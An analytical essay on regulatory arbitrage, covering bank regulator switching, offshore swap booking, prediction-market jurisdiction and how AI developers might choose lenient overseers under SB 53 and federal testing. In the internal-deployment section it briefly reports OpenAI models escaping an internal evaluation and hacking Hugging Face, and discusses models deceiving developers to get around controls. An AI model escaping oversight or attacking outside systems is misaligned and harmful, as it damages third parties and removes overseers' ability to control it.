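*The Death of a Regulator* (Granja and Leuz, 2017) found that soon after getting new examiners, former OTS thrifts reported many more bad loans and set aside more money for losses, compared with banks whose supervision had not changed. Some of those loans had presumably gone bad earlier, but the thrifts had been slow to admit their losses and the OTS had let them.

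The former OTS thrifts increased their lending to small businesses by about 10 percent on average under stricter supervision, although banks often warn that strict supervision will reduce lending. Granja and Leuz compared the thrifts with other banks lending in the same county in the same year, so a stronger local economy can't easily explain the increase.

*Strict Supervision, Bank Lending and Business Activity* (Granja and Leuz, 2018) finds that the average increase in lending came from thrifts with above-average capital, which could absorb the losses that the new supervisors made them recognise. Thrifts with below-average capital cut their small business lending, so strict supervision did have the effect that banks warn about, but mostly at institutions that were already weak.

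Granja and Leuz suggest that strong thrifts passed up profitable loans until they had a stricter regulator because their managers were avoiding unpleasant decisions. The managers may not have wanted to admit that they had approved bad loans, or to stop lending to local businesses they had known for years. The new examiners made them review how they chose and managed loans, which freed up money for better borrowers. In the counties where these thrifts mattered most, more new businesses opened and more old ones closed.

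Other results support this explanation. Lending rose more at thrifts that had to recognise more losses and at thrifts headquartered closer to the new supervisor's local office. Lending also rose especially sharply at thrifts that changed their management practices.

The study covers only one reform, just after a severe crisis, and thrifts differ from other banks in ways that comparing them within the same county cannot account for. Some of the benefit may have come from new examiners looking at old loans, whether or not those examiners were stricter. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a lenient supervisor is always good for the firms it oversees. Many of these thrifts performed better without the OTS, even though their managers might well have chosen to keep it.

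Thrifts could still choose their supervisor after the OTS was abolished, because they could apply for state charters. Agarwal and colleagues mention reports that many small banks switched from federal to state charters after the OTS became part of the OCC. Closing the most lenient agency raises the lowest standard available, but firms can still move to the most lenient one left.

### How the findings fit together

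Rosen's favourable results and Rezende's worrying ones can both be true. Rosen measured profits and failures at banks that switched regulator, mostly in calm years. Rezende measured whether their ratings were accurate, using data that included the crisis. A bank could become more profitable after switching and also have a better rating than it deserved.

Some of the extra profit may have come from lighter supervision. Agarwal and colleagues found that strict examiners reduce reported profits, partly by making banks set aside more money for bad loans. A bank that moves to a softer examiner could therefore report higher profits without running its business any better. Rosen found some evidence against this explanation: banks that moved after 1991 wrote off more loans than comparable banks that stayed. But a bank writes off a loan only after it has accepted the loss, and a soft examiner may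 let it delay doing so. Rosen's profit figures are therefore modest evidence that choice helps banks find a suitable regulator, and they do not show how much the public gained.

The evidence that banks seek out lenient supervisors is fairly good but limited. Countrywide did so, and Colonial probably did too. Rezende's statistical results also suggest that the hidden characteristics that made banks more likely to move also tended to worsen their ratings. But most banks never moved, and many that did had ordinary reasons, such as a merger or lower fees. Still, a regulator that attracts only a few firms can cause serious harm if those firms are large and risky.

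There is also good evidence that supervisors are gentler with banks that choose them. Small state banks that volunteered for OCC supervision tended to get better ratings than they would have had otherwise. The thrifts that Congress sent to the OCC and the FDIC had to recognise losses that their old supervisor had ignored. The two groups are not strictly comparable, since the thrifts came from an unusually lenient agency and arrived after a crisis had made every regulator more careful. Still, a change of supervisor does not seem to weaken oversight in itself, and the danger is greater when the firm decides whether to make the change.

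None of these studies measures how much competition lowers standards for banks that never move. Rezende points out that a regulator worried about losing banks might go easier on all of them. In that case, comparing banks that moved with banks that stayed would miss part of the effect, because both groups would be treated leniently. Burns's fear of a general "competition in laxity", which would be the most harmful version of the problem, therefore remains largely untested.

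Recent moves are just as hard to interpret. In December 2025 the OCC conditionally approved plans by three digital-asset companies, BitGo, Fidelity Digital Assets and Paxos, to swap their state trust charters for national ones. A national charter makes it easier to operate across the country and may impress customers. But the OCC had become much friendlier to the industry that year, so the companies may have wanted a more respected supervisor, a more welcoming one, or both.

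Congress allowed a narrower choice in the GENIUS Act of July 2025, which regulates stablecoins, digital tokens that companies promise to redeem for a fixed amount of money. An issuer with no more than $10 billion of tokens in circulation can choose a state regulator, but only if the state's rules are substantially similar to the federal ones. Larger issuers generally have to accept federal supervision. This limits the damage from a lenient state by setting a minimum standard and by taking the choice away from the firms whose failure would do the most harm. Similar rules may not be enough, though, because state and federal examiners often disagreed about the same banks even when they applied identical rules.

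## What happened when derivatives could move between regulators

A derivatives trader can sometimes move one contract at a time to another regulator, whereas a bank that changes its charter takes its whole business to the new supervisor. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat, an interest rate or a company's shares. A swap is a derivative in which two parties exchange payments over a period, for example a fixed rate of interest for a variable one.

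### Why two American agencies regulate derivatives

The American split is mostly historical. Congress created the SEC in 1934 to protect people who bought shares and bonds. Futures, which fix a price today for a sale at a later date, developed around grain and livestock, and in 1974 Congress gave them to a new agency, the CFTC. Congress's agriculture committees oversee the CFTC and its banking and finance committees oversee the SEC, so neither group has much reason to give up its agency. Kane (1984), in *Regulatory Structure in Futures Markets*, similarly explains multiple regulators as a way to give different political constituencies lasting protection.

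The boundary between the SEC and the CFTC became hard to draw once exchanges wanted to sell futures on financial products. A future on a company's shares is a futures contract, but its value depends on a security. In the Shad-Johnson Accord of 1982, the chairmen of the two agencies agreed that the CFTC would regulate futures on broad stock indexes and that nobody could sell futures on single shares or narrow indexes. In a speech that year, an SEC official said that companies and regulators were both competing beyond their original boundaries.

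### How a product's design can decide its regulator

Congress lifted the ban in 2000 and defined an index as narrow if it has nine or fewer stocks, if any one stock makes up more than 30 percent of its weight, or if the five largest together make up more than 60 percent. A further condition covers stocks that rarely trade. Since the Dodd-Frank Act, the SEC has regulated swaps on narrow stock indexes and the CFTC has regulated swaps on broad ones.

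Whoever designs an index can choose which agency regulates a swap on it. If a customer wants a swap on nine large technology companies with equal weights, the SEC regulates it, because nine companies are too few for a broad index. The bank could instead give each of the nine a weight of 11 percent and add a tenth large company at 1 percent. The index would then have ten companies, none weighted near 30 percent, and the top five would add up to 55 percent. It would count as broad, and the CFTC would regulate the swap, although 99 percent of the index would still be the same nine companies.

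Exchanges fought over the same boundary in 1989. The SEC let stock exchanges offer index participations, contracts that tracked a stock index without the buyer owning any of the shares. The CFTC (1989) argued that it had jurisdiction if these were futures, but denied wanting "turf battles". A federal appeals court ruled that year that they were futures, which stock exchanges could not offer, and trading ended. The American Stock Exchange then designed a fund that held the actual shares, so it was clearly a security. The fund opened in 1993 as the first American exchange-traded fund, a type of product millions of people now own.

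Kane would probably have approved of that outcome. Kane argued that when agencies' responsibilities overlap, their competition helps regulation adapt to new technology and to products that firms invent to get around existing rules, which should produce a more efficient regulatory structure over time. The exchange-traded fund illustrates this argument well, but the 1982 accord fits it poorly because the agencies settled their rivalry partly by banning a product for 18 years.

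Efficiency in Kane's sense also depends on how the cost of regulation compares with the *perceived* probability of trouble, such as fraud or widespread financial instability. If everyone underestimates that probability, competition between agencies can produce regulation suited to the wrong estimate. In 2000 Congress exempted most swaps from regulation, and in 2008 swaps helped bring down several large financial companies.

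### How removing a guarantee moved a swap abroad

Dodd-Frank reversed that exemption in 2010. It required dealers to report their swaps and to trade the most common ones on electronic platforms open to many buyers and sellers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Dodd-Frank Trade Mandate* (2016) put outstanding interest rate swaps, which these rules covered, at about $320 trillion in June 2015. That is the notional amount, the sum on which the parties calculate their payments, and the money at risk is far smaller.

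Large American banks trade swaps through companies abroad, so the CFTC had to decide which of those trades its rules covered. The statute covered foreign activities with a "direct and significant connection" to American commerce, and in July 2013 the CFTC issued guidance on what this meant. American Banker's *Bank Moves to Avoid Overseas Swap Rules Watched by Treasury* explains that the agency would scrutinise a foreign affiliate less closely if its American parent did not guarantee its trades. An affiliate is a separate company in the same group, unlike a branch, which is legally part of the bank.

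A bank could use this distinction as follows:

1. A New York bank owns an affiliate in London, which agrees a swap with a French bank.
2. The New York parent guarantees the swap, so it must pay if the affiliate cannot. This guarantee brings the trade under the CFTC's rules.
3. The bank asks the French bank to sign a new contract without the guarantee. The CFTC's guidance counted only "explicit" promises of support, so the parent can go on owning and funding the affiliate.
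4. The swap is now legally between two foreign companies with no American guarantor. The rule on electronic trading no longer applies, although some duties remain, such as reporting the trade to a central database.

A derivative can move from one regulator to another while its interest rates, its payment dates and the owner of its profits all stay the same. Nobody has to move an office or find a new customer.

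In *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation*, a Reuters report, Levinson (2015) cited a lawyer who worked with many of the banks and estimated that by mid-2014 the five biggest American banks had changed "hundreds of thousands" of contracts in this way. In the market where dealers trade euro interest rate swaps with each other, American banks' monthly volume fell from more than $1 trillion in January 2013 to $125 billion in August 2014. The banks were trading as much as ever, but their London affiliates now appeared in the data as European.

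The banks had helped create this loophole through lobbying. They met with the CFTC more than 300 times between 2010 and 2013, while it was writing the rules, and pushed for a narrow definition of a guarantee.

Bank executives told Levinson they removed guarantees because European trading platforms were turning American banks away to avoid coming under the CFTC themselves, and because foreign clients were threatening to move to banks the American rules did not cover. This is plausible, and it means some of the pressure came from the banks' customers. The banks' lobbying group also argued that removing guarantees reduced the danger to the American financial system.

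### Whether the risk moved too

The move was regulatory arbitrage only if the risk stayed roughly where it was. According to the Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee's *Regulating Cross-Border Swaps Transactions of US Banking Affiliates* (2015), a major aim of the derivatives rules was to make another American bailout less likely. If parents would really let their London affiliates fail, removing the guarantees served that aim, because the affiliates' clients would bear the losses and the parents in New York would lose only what they had invested.

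Clients did not behave as if they had taken on much more risk. Investors told Levinson that prices hardly changed when the guarantees disappeared, although a client who expected a parent not to pay without a guarantee should have wanted better terms. But some clients had little bargaining power. JPMorgan told one hedge fund to sign or find another bank.

Banks have also rescued businesses they had no legal duty to support. In December 2007 Citigroup took $49 billion of assets from investment vehicles onto its own balance sheet, mainly to protect its reputation. Much of the risk therefore probably stayed in the United States. The Federal Reserve still supervised the banks' worldwide operations, so they had escaped one regulator's trading rules but not all American oversight.

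### How the CFTC responded

The CFTC began to hear about the practice in early 2014. In June, according to Madigan's *100% not guaranteed*, CFTC staff questioned one bank that had removed guarantees from its London affiliate's contracts with about 20 foreign dealers. In July the agency wrote to the five largest American dealers to ask for information.

A year later the CFTC's chairman, Timothy Massad, proposed covering some offshore affiliates whether or not they had a guarantee. Coverage would depend on the affiliate's place in an American group instead of the wording of its contracts, according to Fox Business' *CFTC Looks to Close Swaps Loophole for Large Banks*. But the proposal applied only to the collateral that parties must set aside against losses. The CFTC adopted it in 2016. That October it proposed a wider version, which it never completed.

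A 2020 rule replaced much of the earlier guidance. It kept the guarantee as an important test and added a category for foreign subsidiaries that posed a significant risk to an American parent, but the category excluded subsidiaries of bank groups that the Federal Reserve already supervised. The CFTC was relying on the Federal Reserve to oversee them, which is reasonable if the Federal Reserve checks the same things. But the Federal Reserve mainly looks at whether a bank is sound, and a rule that makes dealers compete on an open platform has a different purpose.

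### How much of the shift was avoidance

Trading might have moved to Europe anyway, since most euro swaps trade there. Benos, Payne and Vasios (2018), in *Centralized Trading, Transparency and Interest Rate Swap Market Liquidity*, had unusually good data for separating these explanations. They obtained records from LCH, a London clearing house that stands between the two sides of a swap and handled about half the world's interest rate swaps. The records identified the parties, so the researchers could work out where each was trading from. With further data from an American trade database, they had almost 629,000 trade reports from January 2013 to September 2014.

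The American platforms opened under the new rules in October 2013, and trading on them became mandatory for certain swaps in February 2014. The requirement applied if at least one party was American. Benos and colleagues compared dollar swaps, which often involved American parties, with euro swaps, which involved them less often.

| Measure | Before the platforms opened | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
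| Share of euro swap volume between American and foreign parties | About 20% | About 5% |
| American desks' share of euro trading between dealers, at banks with large desks in and outside the US | About 25% | About 5% |
| Share of dollar swap volume between American and foreign parties | About 50% | No clear change |

The second row is the most useful because it tracks the same banks. Their London and other foreign desks took over most of the euro trades that their American desks had previously made with other dealers. Dealers that already did more than 90 percent of their trading from Europe saw almost no change. If American banks had been losing business to European rivals, those dealers should have gained.

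Trades between dealers and their clients did not shift either. Clients had less reason to avoid the platforms because the new rules made trading cheaper for them. Benos and colleagues estimated that the rules saved users of dollar swaps about $3 million to $6 million a day, relative to users of euro swaps. American clients who traded often also each added about 1.6 dealers to the roughly nine they already used. The researchers suggest that dealers moved their trades with each other to Europe to keep potential competitors out.

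Benos and colleagues call these results consistent with deliberate avoidance, "although not direct proof". The timing and the shift within individual banks make ordinary market change an unlikely explanation for most of the movement. The data are less clear about who wanted to avoid the rule. An American bank may have moved a trade for its own benefit, or a European dealer may have refused to trade with an American desk. The American rule caused the move in either case, but the American bank sought lighter regulation only in the first.

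The scale of the shift is also easy to exaggerate. Over the whole period, about 80 percent of euro swap trading was between foreign parties, so most of the market was never subject to the American trading rule. The fall of nearly 90 percent that Levinson reported was in American banks' recorded share of one segment, and much of it came from changing which legal entity was named in the contract.

If different rules caused the split, aligning them should help to repair it, as Benos and colleagues predicted in an article for VoxEU. The European Union introduced its own trading requirement in January 2018. But the American and European authorities had also agreed to recognise each other's platforms, so later trading patterns cannot show the effect of the European rule alone.

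### Whether double regulation killed single-stock futures

A single-stock future fixes the price at which a trader will buy or sell one company's shares on a later date. When Congress legalised the product in 2000, it gave the SEC and the CFTC joint authority over it. Two American exchanges, OneChicago and NQLX, opened in November 2002, but NQLX closed in 2004 and OneChicago in September 2020. Supporters of the product have often blamed its failure on the need to satisfy two agencies.

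The SEC had warned against simply repealing the 1982 accord, because securities and futures came under very different rules. Congress tried to reconcile the two systems, but some of the results were awkward. The law tied deposits to the rules for stock options, so traders had to deposit 20 percent of a contract's value, or $2,000 for $10,000 of shares. The deposit for a future on a broad index was often much smaller. From 2007, large investors could use a system that based deposits on the risk of their whole portfolio and often required about 15 percent on shares and options. The agencies did not lower the 20 percent requirement to 15 percent until October 2020, a month after OneChicago had closed.

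That delay is fairly good evidence that joint oversight made the rules slow to change. But the duplication was lighter than it sounds, because an exchange already licensed by one agency could register with the other by filing a notice instead of getting a second full approval.

American traders also had a close substitute in stock options. A call option is the right to buy a share at a set price, and a put option is the right to sell one at a set price. Suppose a trader buys a call at $100 and sells someone else a put at $100, both for the same date. If the share ends at $110, the trader gains $10 on the call. If it ends at $90, the trader loses $10 on the put. Ignoring what the options cost, the trader's gain or loss is always the final share price minus $100, the same as on a future bought at $100.

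Options had traded on American exchanges since 1973 and attracted many buyers and sellers during the 18-year ban on single-stock futures. A new market has trouble competing with an established one because traders prefer to go where they can find someone to trade with. Even with a single regulator, single-stock futures might well have failed.

India is the usual counterexample. Its National Stock Exchange launched single-stock futures in 2001 under one regulator, and they became hugely popular. But India had just banned a traditional system that let traders postpone payment for shares, so many people wanted a replacement, and it had no large, established options market. India therefore differed in both the number of regulators and the competition the product faced.

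Double regulation probably made single-stock futures more expensive and slower to improve, but the claim that it caused their failure is unproven. The exchanges could not avoid either agency, yet their customers could get almost the same result from options, which only the SEC regulated. Overlapping jurisdiction, even when strict, protects fewer people if they can take the same risk through a product that only one agency oversees.

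### Prediction markets and state gambling law

Kalshi, the best-known American prediction market, lets people trade what it calls event contracts, which cover events such as elections and football games. A contract might pay $1 if a team wins and nothing if it loses. If it costs 60 cents, the buyer risks that amount to gain 40 cents, much as in a bet with a bookmaker. Kalshi holds a federal licence from the CFTC, but state officials say it is running a sports betting business without a state gambling licence and ignoring rules such as the ban on betting by people under 21.

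The dispute is about whether federal and state jurisdiction overlap. Kalshi argues that the contracts are swaps, so only the CFTC has authority over them. The states argue that an operator must satisfy their gambling regulators even if it holds a federal licence. If Kalshi wins, other companies that want to take sports bets may be able to choose federal rules over state ones by offering the bets as event contracts.

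A traditional bookmaker takes the other side of a customer's bet and gains when the customer loses, whereas an exchange mainly matches customers with each other and charges a fee. That difference is a valid reason to regulate the two differently. But a customer who stakes too much on a football game faces nearly the same danger with either, and the state rules on licences and age exist largely to protect that customer.

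Four federal appeals courts ruled on the question in 2026.

| Appeals court | State | Can the state apply its gambling law to sports contracts? |
|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit | New Jersey | No |
| Ninth Circuit, August 28 | Nevada | Probably |
| Sixth Circuit, September 25 | Ohio and Tennessee | Yes |
| Fourth Circuit, November 17 | Maryland | Yes, at least while the case continues |

Levy (2026), in *Federal appeals court panel gives Nevada a win in its fight*, reported that the federal appeals court refused to let Kalshi resume trading in Nevada while the case went on. Kalshi had already blocked contracts on sports, entertainment and elections in the state. The judges sent the question of election contracts back to a lower court.

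In the Ohio and Tennessee case, all three judges sided with the states and rejected both parts of Kalshi's argument. They held that sports contracts are not swaps, and that federal commodities law would not protect them from state gambling law even if they were (Tupikova, 2026, *Sixth Circuit Rules 3-0 That Ohio and Tennessee Can Enforce Gambling Law*).

The Maryland decision was closer. Two judges ruled for the state but gave different reasons, and the third accepted Kalshi's view that the contracts are swaps under the CFTC's sole authority (Raymond, 2026, *Kalshi loses bid to prevent Maryland from policing prediction market*). New Jersey had asked the Supreme Court in September to settle the matter. Ohio, 38 other states and the District of Columbia supported the request (Tupikova, 2026, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*). The Court had not taken up the question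 by the time of the Maryland ruling, so the answer still depended on where a customer lived.

The CFTC now firmly sides with the industry. In October it proposed rules asserting its "exclusive jurisdiction" over event contracts (Law360, *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*). In November it told exchanges that they may not restrict access by state, and gave them 30 days to stop or explain why they do it (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Tells Prediction Exchanges to End State Geofencing*). An exchange could then be under a state order to exclude that state's residents and a federal instruction to admit them.

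Shaw (2026) argues in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets* that industry-friendly officials are misapplying the law and limiting their own agency's powers. A wish to please the industry is hard to distinguish from a sincere view of the law or an agency's ordinary desire for more jurisdiction. State regulators have mostly gone to court to defend their rules rather than relaxing them to win Kalshi over, so this is not the general competition in laxity that Burns feared.

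The CFTC, Kalshi's preferred regulator, has also changed its position before. In 2023 it blocked Kalshi's contracts on control of Congress, and Kalshi had to sue to offer them. A company that puts itself under a single friendly regulator risks losing that advantage if a later administration appoints less friendly officials.

### What moves easily and what does not

The swap dealers moved their booking location, which is the legal company and office in whose name a trade appears. The move was cheap because they already had staff, licences and clients in London, and the new contracts took them outside a rule that depended on a parent company's guarantee. Trading in dollar swaps hardly moved, because so many of the parties were American that dealers could not easily avoid trading with them.

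Customers are much harder to move. Kalshi could not take Nevada's gamblers to another state, so it needed the courts to accept a different legal category for its product. When the courts refused, Kalshi could not serve those customers.

The evidence from swaps therefore applies best to AI rules that depend on something a developer can change with paperwork, such as which subsidiary owns a model or signs the customer contract. It applies much less to rules that cover every model offered to people in a particular place. A developer could escape those only by giving up its customers there or by persuading a court or legislature that the rules do not apply. Giving up a market the size of California or the European Union would usually cost far more than a new contract.

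## Where an AI developer can choose its overseer

A frontier developer has no charter to swap, so it cannot change regulator the way Countrywide did, but it has less formal choices. It can decline a voluntary test, keep a model inside the company or hold a product back from one country, and in Illinois it will hire its own auditor. There seems to be no confirmed case of a frontier developer leaving one overseer for a more lenient one, but such a move could easily go unnoticed because a company can turn down federal testing without telling anyone.

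The shopping argument assumes that a firm can choose its overseer and that it gains more from a lighter one than it spends on switching. The table shows whether the main options meet both conditions and what developers have done.

| Option | Is the choice real? | Is it cheap? | What developers have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline federal testing, or release a model in a form it does not cover | Yes | Free in law, but politically risky | The five leading American developers have all agreed to CAISI testing |
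| Follow a federal standard for incident reports instead of California's | Only once California designates one | Probably | OpenAI asked for a much wider version in 2025 |
| Stay beneath a computing or revenue threshold | Yes, for smaller developers | Not for a leading developer | No confirmed case |
| Use a model only inside the company | Yes, under many rules | Yes | Internal use is common, but nobody has shown that avoidance is the motive |
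| Pick a national test scheme in the EU | Yes, for some AI products | Probably | Predicted only |
| Delay or withhold a product in a strict market | Yes | A delay may be, but leaving a large market is not | Meta and Apple have done so in Europe |
| Move headquarters | Yes, but it escapes few duties | No | No confirmed case |

### Federal testing before release

A developer that joins the voluntary federal scheme cannot choose which agency reviews its models. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that various officials would carry out the review. CAISI's agreements are a separate route. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the centre had already run more than 40 evaluations when it signed its newest agreements, and that developers also supply versions with weaker safeguards for testing. A company that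 wanted as little scrutiny as possible would probably not supply those versions.

The scheme covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights (the numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs) to themselves. A developer can therefore avoid testing by publishing a model's weights, however capable the model is. This would be very expensive for OpenAI or Anthropic, because anyone could then run the model without paying them. A company that already publishes its weights gets the exemption at no extra cost. No developer is known to have published weights to avoid testing, but the exemption is poorly matched to the risk, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

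Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. That makes the results more relevant to customers, but it leaves earlier versions untested while employees may already be using them.

Developers can legally decline, but after the export controls of June 2026 they had reason to fear the consequences. The agreement Fortune reported from the August White House meeting is therefore weak evidence of how much scrutiny companies would accept if refusing carried no risk.

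### Replacing California's reports with federal ones

SB 53 contains an equivalence provision, under which a developer can satisfy California's rules on incident reports by following a federal standard. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets out how this works:

1. The Office of Emergency Services designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its reporting standards must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and it must aim to detect or reduce catastrophic risk.
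2. A developer tells the office that it intends to follow the federal standard.
3. California treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it meets that standard.
4. If the developer falls short, it has broken California's law as well.

The developer can choose only after the office designates a federal standard, and the office must withdraw the designation if that standard stops qualifying. A federal standard can replace California's only if it is about as strict or stricter, so on paper the choice should not lower the requirement much.

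This arrangement still has drawbacks. The federal standard does not have to include reports to California, so the state could keep its power to punish a missed report but no longer receive regular reports of incidents. It would be a weak backup if it never learned of an incident. Two agencies may also apply the same rules differently, as bank examiners did.

OpenAI had asked for much more. Seven weeks before Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, sent him a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). Lehane proposed that California treat a developer as compliant once it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI.

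This would have covered the state's frontier safety requirements generally, and the developer would have qualified by signing. It could have satisfied California by making an agreement with a testing centre that cannot fine it or stop a release. The European half of the proposal was stronger, because the Commission has since gained enforcement powers over the developers the code covers.

Lehane argued that duplicate rules waste effort, and that federal and European bodies can run tests that a state cannot, including tests that need classified information. That is a good reason not to build a testing laboratory in every state, but a weaker reason to drop SB 53's duties, which mostly require developers to publish plans and report incidents. The newsletter writer nomadsvagabonds called OpenAI's request "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage" in *The Safe Harbor Trap*. More precisely,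 OpenAI was lobbying for a choice that could have made arbitrage possible, and California enacted a much narrower one.

### Staying beneath a threshold

SB 53 has a threshold of 10^26 operations, and its fullest duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

The law blocks some simple ways to avoid these thresholds. The operations count includes later training as well as the original run, so a developer that uses 0.8 × 10^26 operations at first and 0.3 × 10^26 afterwards reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and is covered. Revenue includes that of affiliated companies, so putting the model in a small subsidiary does not reduce the revenue that counts. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue does not have to publish a safety framework, but it must still report critical incidents and publish basic information about each new frontier model.

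Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers, may expose a gap in the law. The law's list of what to count does not mention the computing that went into the larger model, so the small model might inherit much of the larger one's ability and still stay below 10^26.

Limiting the size of its models would probably make a leading developer fall behind its rivals, which is far worse for it than having to write reports. Limiting size is more attractive to a company slightly behind the frontier. California would have trouble noticing that a company had done this, because the state has no register of covered developers. Researchers could look for an unusual cluster of models just below the size threshold, but few companies train models that large, and many keep their models' size secret.

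The European threshold is harder for developers to rely on than California's. CSIS notes that the EU can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations if it poses a systemic risk, so a developer that stops just short of the threshold may still come under the strictest duties. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes.

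### Using a model only inside the company

Rules that take effect when a developer releases a model may not cover one that only its employees use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared the laws of the EU, California and New York with a proposed federal law, as they stood in January 2026. They trace this gap to product regulation, which assumes that a company finishes developing a product before anyone uses it and that the danger comes from use outside the company.

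A model inside the company may be more dangerous than the public version. Internally, developers often use "helpful-only" models, which are built to comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to read the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems.

California's law only partly covers internal use. A developer must publish a report when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. For internal use, a large developer must address the risks in its safety framework and send the state a summary of its risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summary need not include the underlying test data. The framework must also explain how the company reviews risks before using a model "extensively" internally, but the law does not define that word, so the developer has a good deal of control over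 when the review happens.

The EU's wording seems to cover a company's internal use of its own systems, except those built solely for scientific research. Under the proposed federal law, regulators could enforce the rules only after an external release, so a company could use a dangerous model internally for years.

A developer gives up almost nothing by taking this option, because it wants its best models for its own work anyway. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90 percent of the company's internal code. The statement is evidence of heavy internal use, but not of a wish to escape regulation. A release rule might still deter a company that was already unsure whether to publish a model.

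The OpenAI models that escaped in July 2026 were still in an internal evaluation when they hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is debatable whether SB 53 would require a developer to report such a breakout. If nobody is hurt or killed and the damage is not catastrophic, the developer must report it only if the model deceived the developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Even then, the developer need not report it if the test was designed to provoke that deception.

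### Choosing a test scheme in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, schemes in which a company tests a product for a limited time under an authority's supervision. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns that national differences could encourage "sandbox arbitrage". A company might go to the country whose officials interpret an unclear duty most leniently, then rely on their advice when selling the product elsewhere. Ahern based this prediction on a study of national plans in June 2025, before most schemes could produce any evidence.

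A developer would gain only a limited advantage from choosing its sandbox. Taking part is voluntary, the authority cannot relax the law during the test, and finishing does not create a presumption that the product complies. Unlike the national approvals that Volkswagen obtained, a sandbox does not give a product access to the whole EU market. Ahern is equally worried that companies will ignore sandboxes, partly because they fear exposing confidential information.

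Frontier developers have even less to gain, because the sandboxes mainly serve companies with "high-risk" products, such as software that filters job applicants, and small European companies get priority. The Commission's AI Office supervises the general-purpose models themselves, so a frontier developer would have a real choice of sandbox only if it built a high-risk product.

### Holding a product back

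Withholding a product is the option companies have most clearly used. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold report that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Privacy and competition law can also cause such uncertainty, so the delays do not show how companies respond to AI safety rules.

A developer's threat to delay a launch in Europe is much more believable than a threat to leave, because a delay costs far less. The developer in the earlier example earns $50 billion a year and expects a new model to add $2.5 billion. If a quarter of both comes from Europe, holding the model back there for 90 days would cost about $154 million in revenue, while leaving would cost $12.5 billion a year before counting the new model.

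A company that keeps a model out of Europe gives up customers, and Europeans lose access to the product, so this is not quite arbitrage. But if the model could help someone start an epidemic, keeping it out of Europe would do little to protect Europeans while people could use it elsewhere.

### What developers ask for

The shopping argument also depends on firms wanting leniency above all, and OpenAI's record is mixed. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company fought California's first frontier bill and did not support SB 53 until the governor had signed it. OpenAI then backed stronger versions in New York and Illinois.

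In August 2026 OpenAI went further and asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require monitoring for serious incidents during model training and evaluation, and stronger security throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). This would close part of the gap around internal use. The company has also endorsed California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors (Washington Examiner, *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*).

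The request came a month after the Hugging Face hack, so OpenAI had a reputation to repair. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could also form a "moat" against smaller rivals if they eventually applied to more companies. If compliance cost every developer $100 million a year, for example, that would be 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 20 percent for one that earns $500 million. Kimura added that the protections might still be necessary, which seems right, since a rule can be good even if a company supports it for selfish reasons.

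Developers may gain more by influencing who regulates them than by switching regulators. A company that switches bears the burden alone, while one that lobbies successfully can change the overseer for the whole industry without losing a customer. In July 2026, Lehane argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the federal government should lead testing through a stronger CAISI, and that states should pass matching laws and leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts.

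The lobbying is documented, but the claim that the resulting overseer would be more lenient is only a prediction. The same article called for independent audits, incident reports, strong security standards and whistleblower protection. CAISI also has expertise that most states lack. The proposal would look more like an attempt to get lenient oversight if OpenAI wanted CAISI to replace other overseers without gaining any power to compel developers. The stakes would be higher if Congress also overrode the state laws.

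Legislatures seem to respond to opposition. CSIS found that early versions of New York's law and an intermediate version of SB 53 required outside evaluation of models, but neither final law did. The requirement had met fierce opposition in New York. CSIS also observed that the state bills that passed were the modest ones that resembled what developers already did.

### What overseers want from developers

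For overseers to loosen their standards, they must also gain from attracting firms. CAISI can't test models without developers' goodwill, and the NSA wants to use the models itself. DiMolfetta reports that a June directive told intelligence and defence agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with the industry and get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute over export controls.

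The NSA's director decides which models need extra scrutiny, while the agency depends on the same companies for its tools. That could make the agency reluctant to offend a developer. But the agency also has good reason to want dangerous flaws found, and the directive encourages agencies to use several suppliers, which makes losing one less serious. There is no evidence so far that the NSA has been lenient with a model to keep access to it.

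CAISI came under pressure from the White House. In June, the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cited reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings.

### How countries and companies respond to each other

Governments may compete for AI companies more openly than agencies do. Lancieri and colleagues describe AI regulation as a game in which governments and companies take turns. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade, which here includes using loopholes. The government can tolerate the evasion or enforce harder, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad. As a last move, a company can leave the market.

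When a developer can choose its overseer within one country, the result can be no regulation, general compliance, partial evasion or withdrawal. Companies are more likely to comply when evasion would cost more, or when they fear stricter rules later. That fear may help explain why developers accepted a voluntary federal scheme soon after the June export controls.

Between countries, Lancieri and colleagues foresee four possible outcomes.

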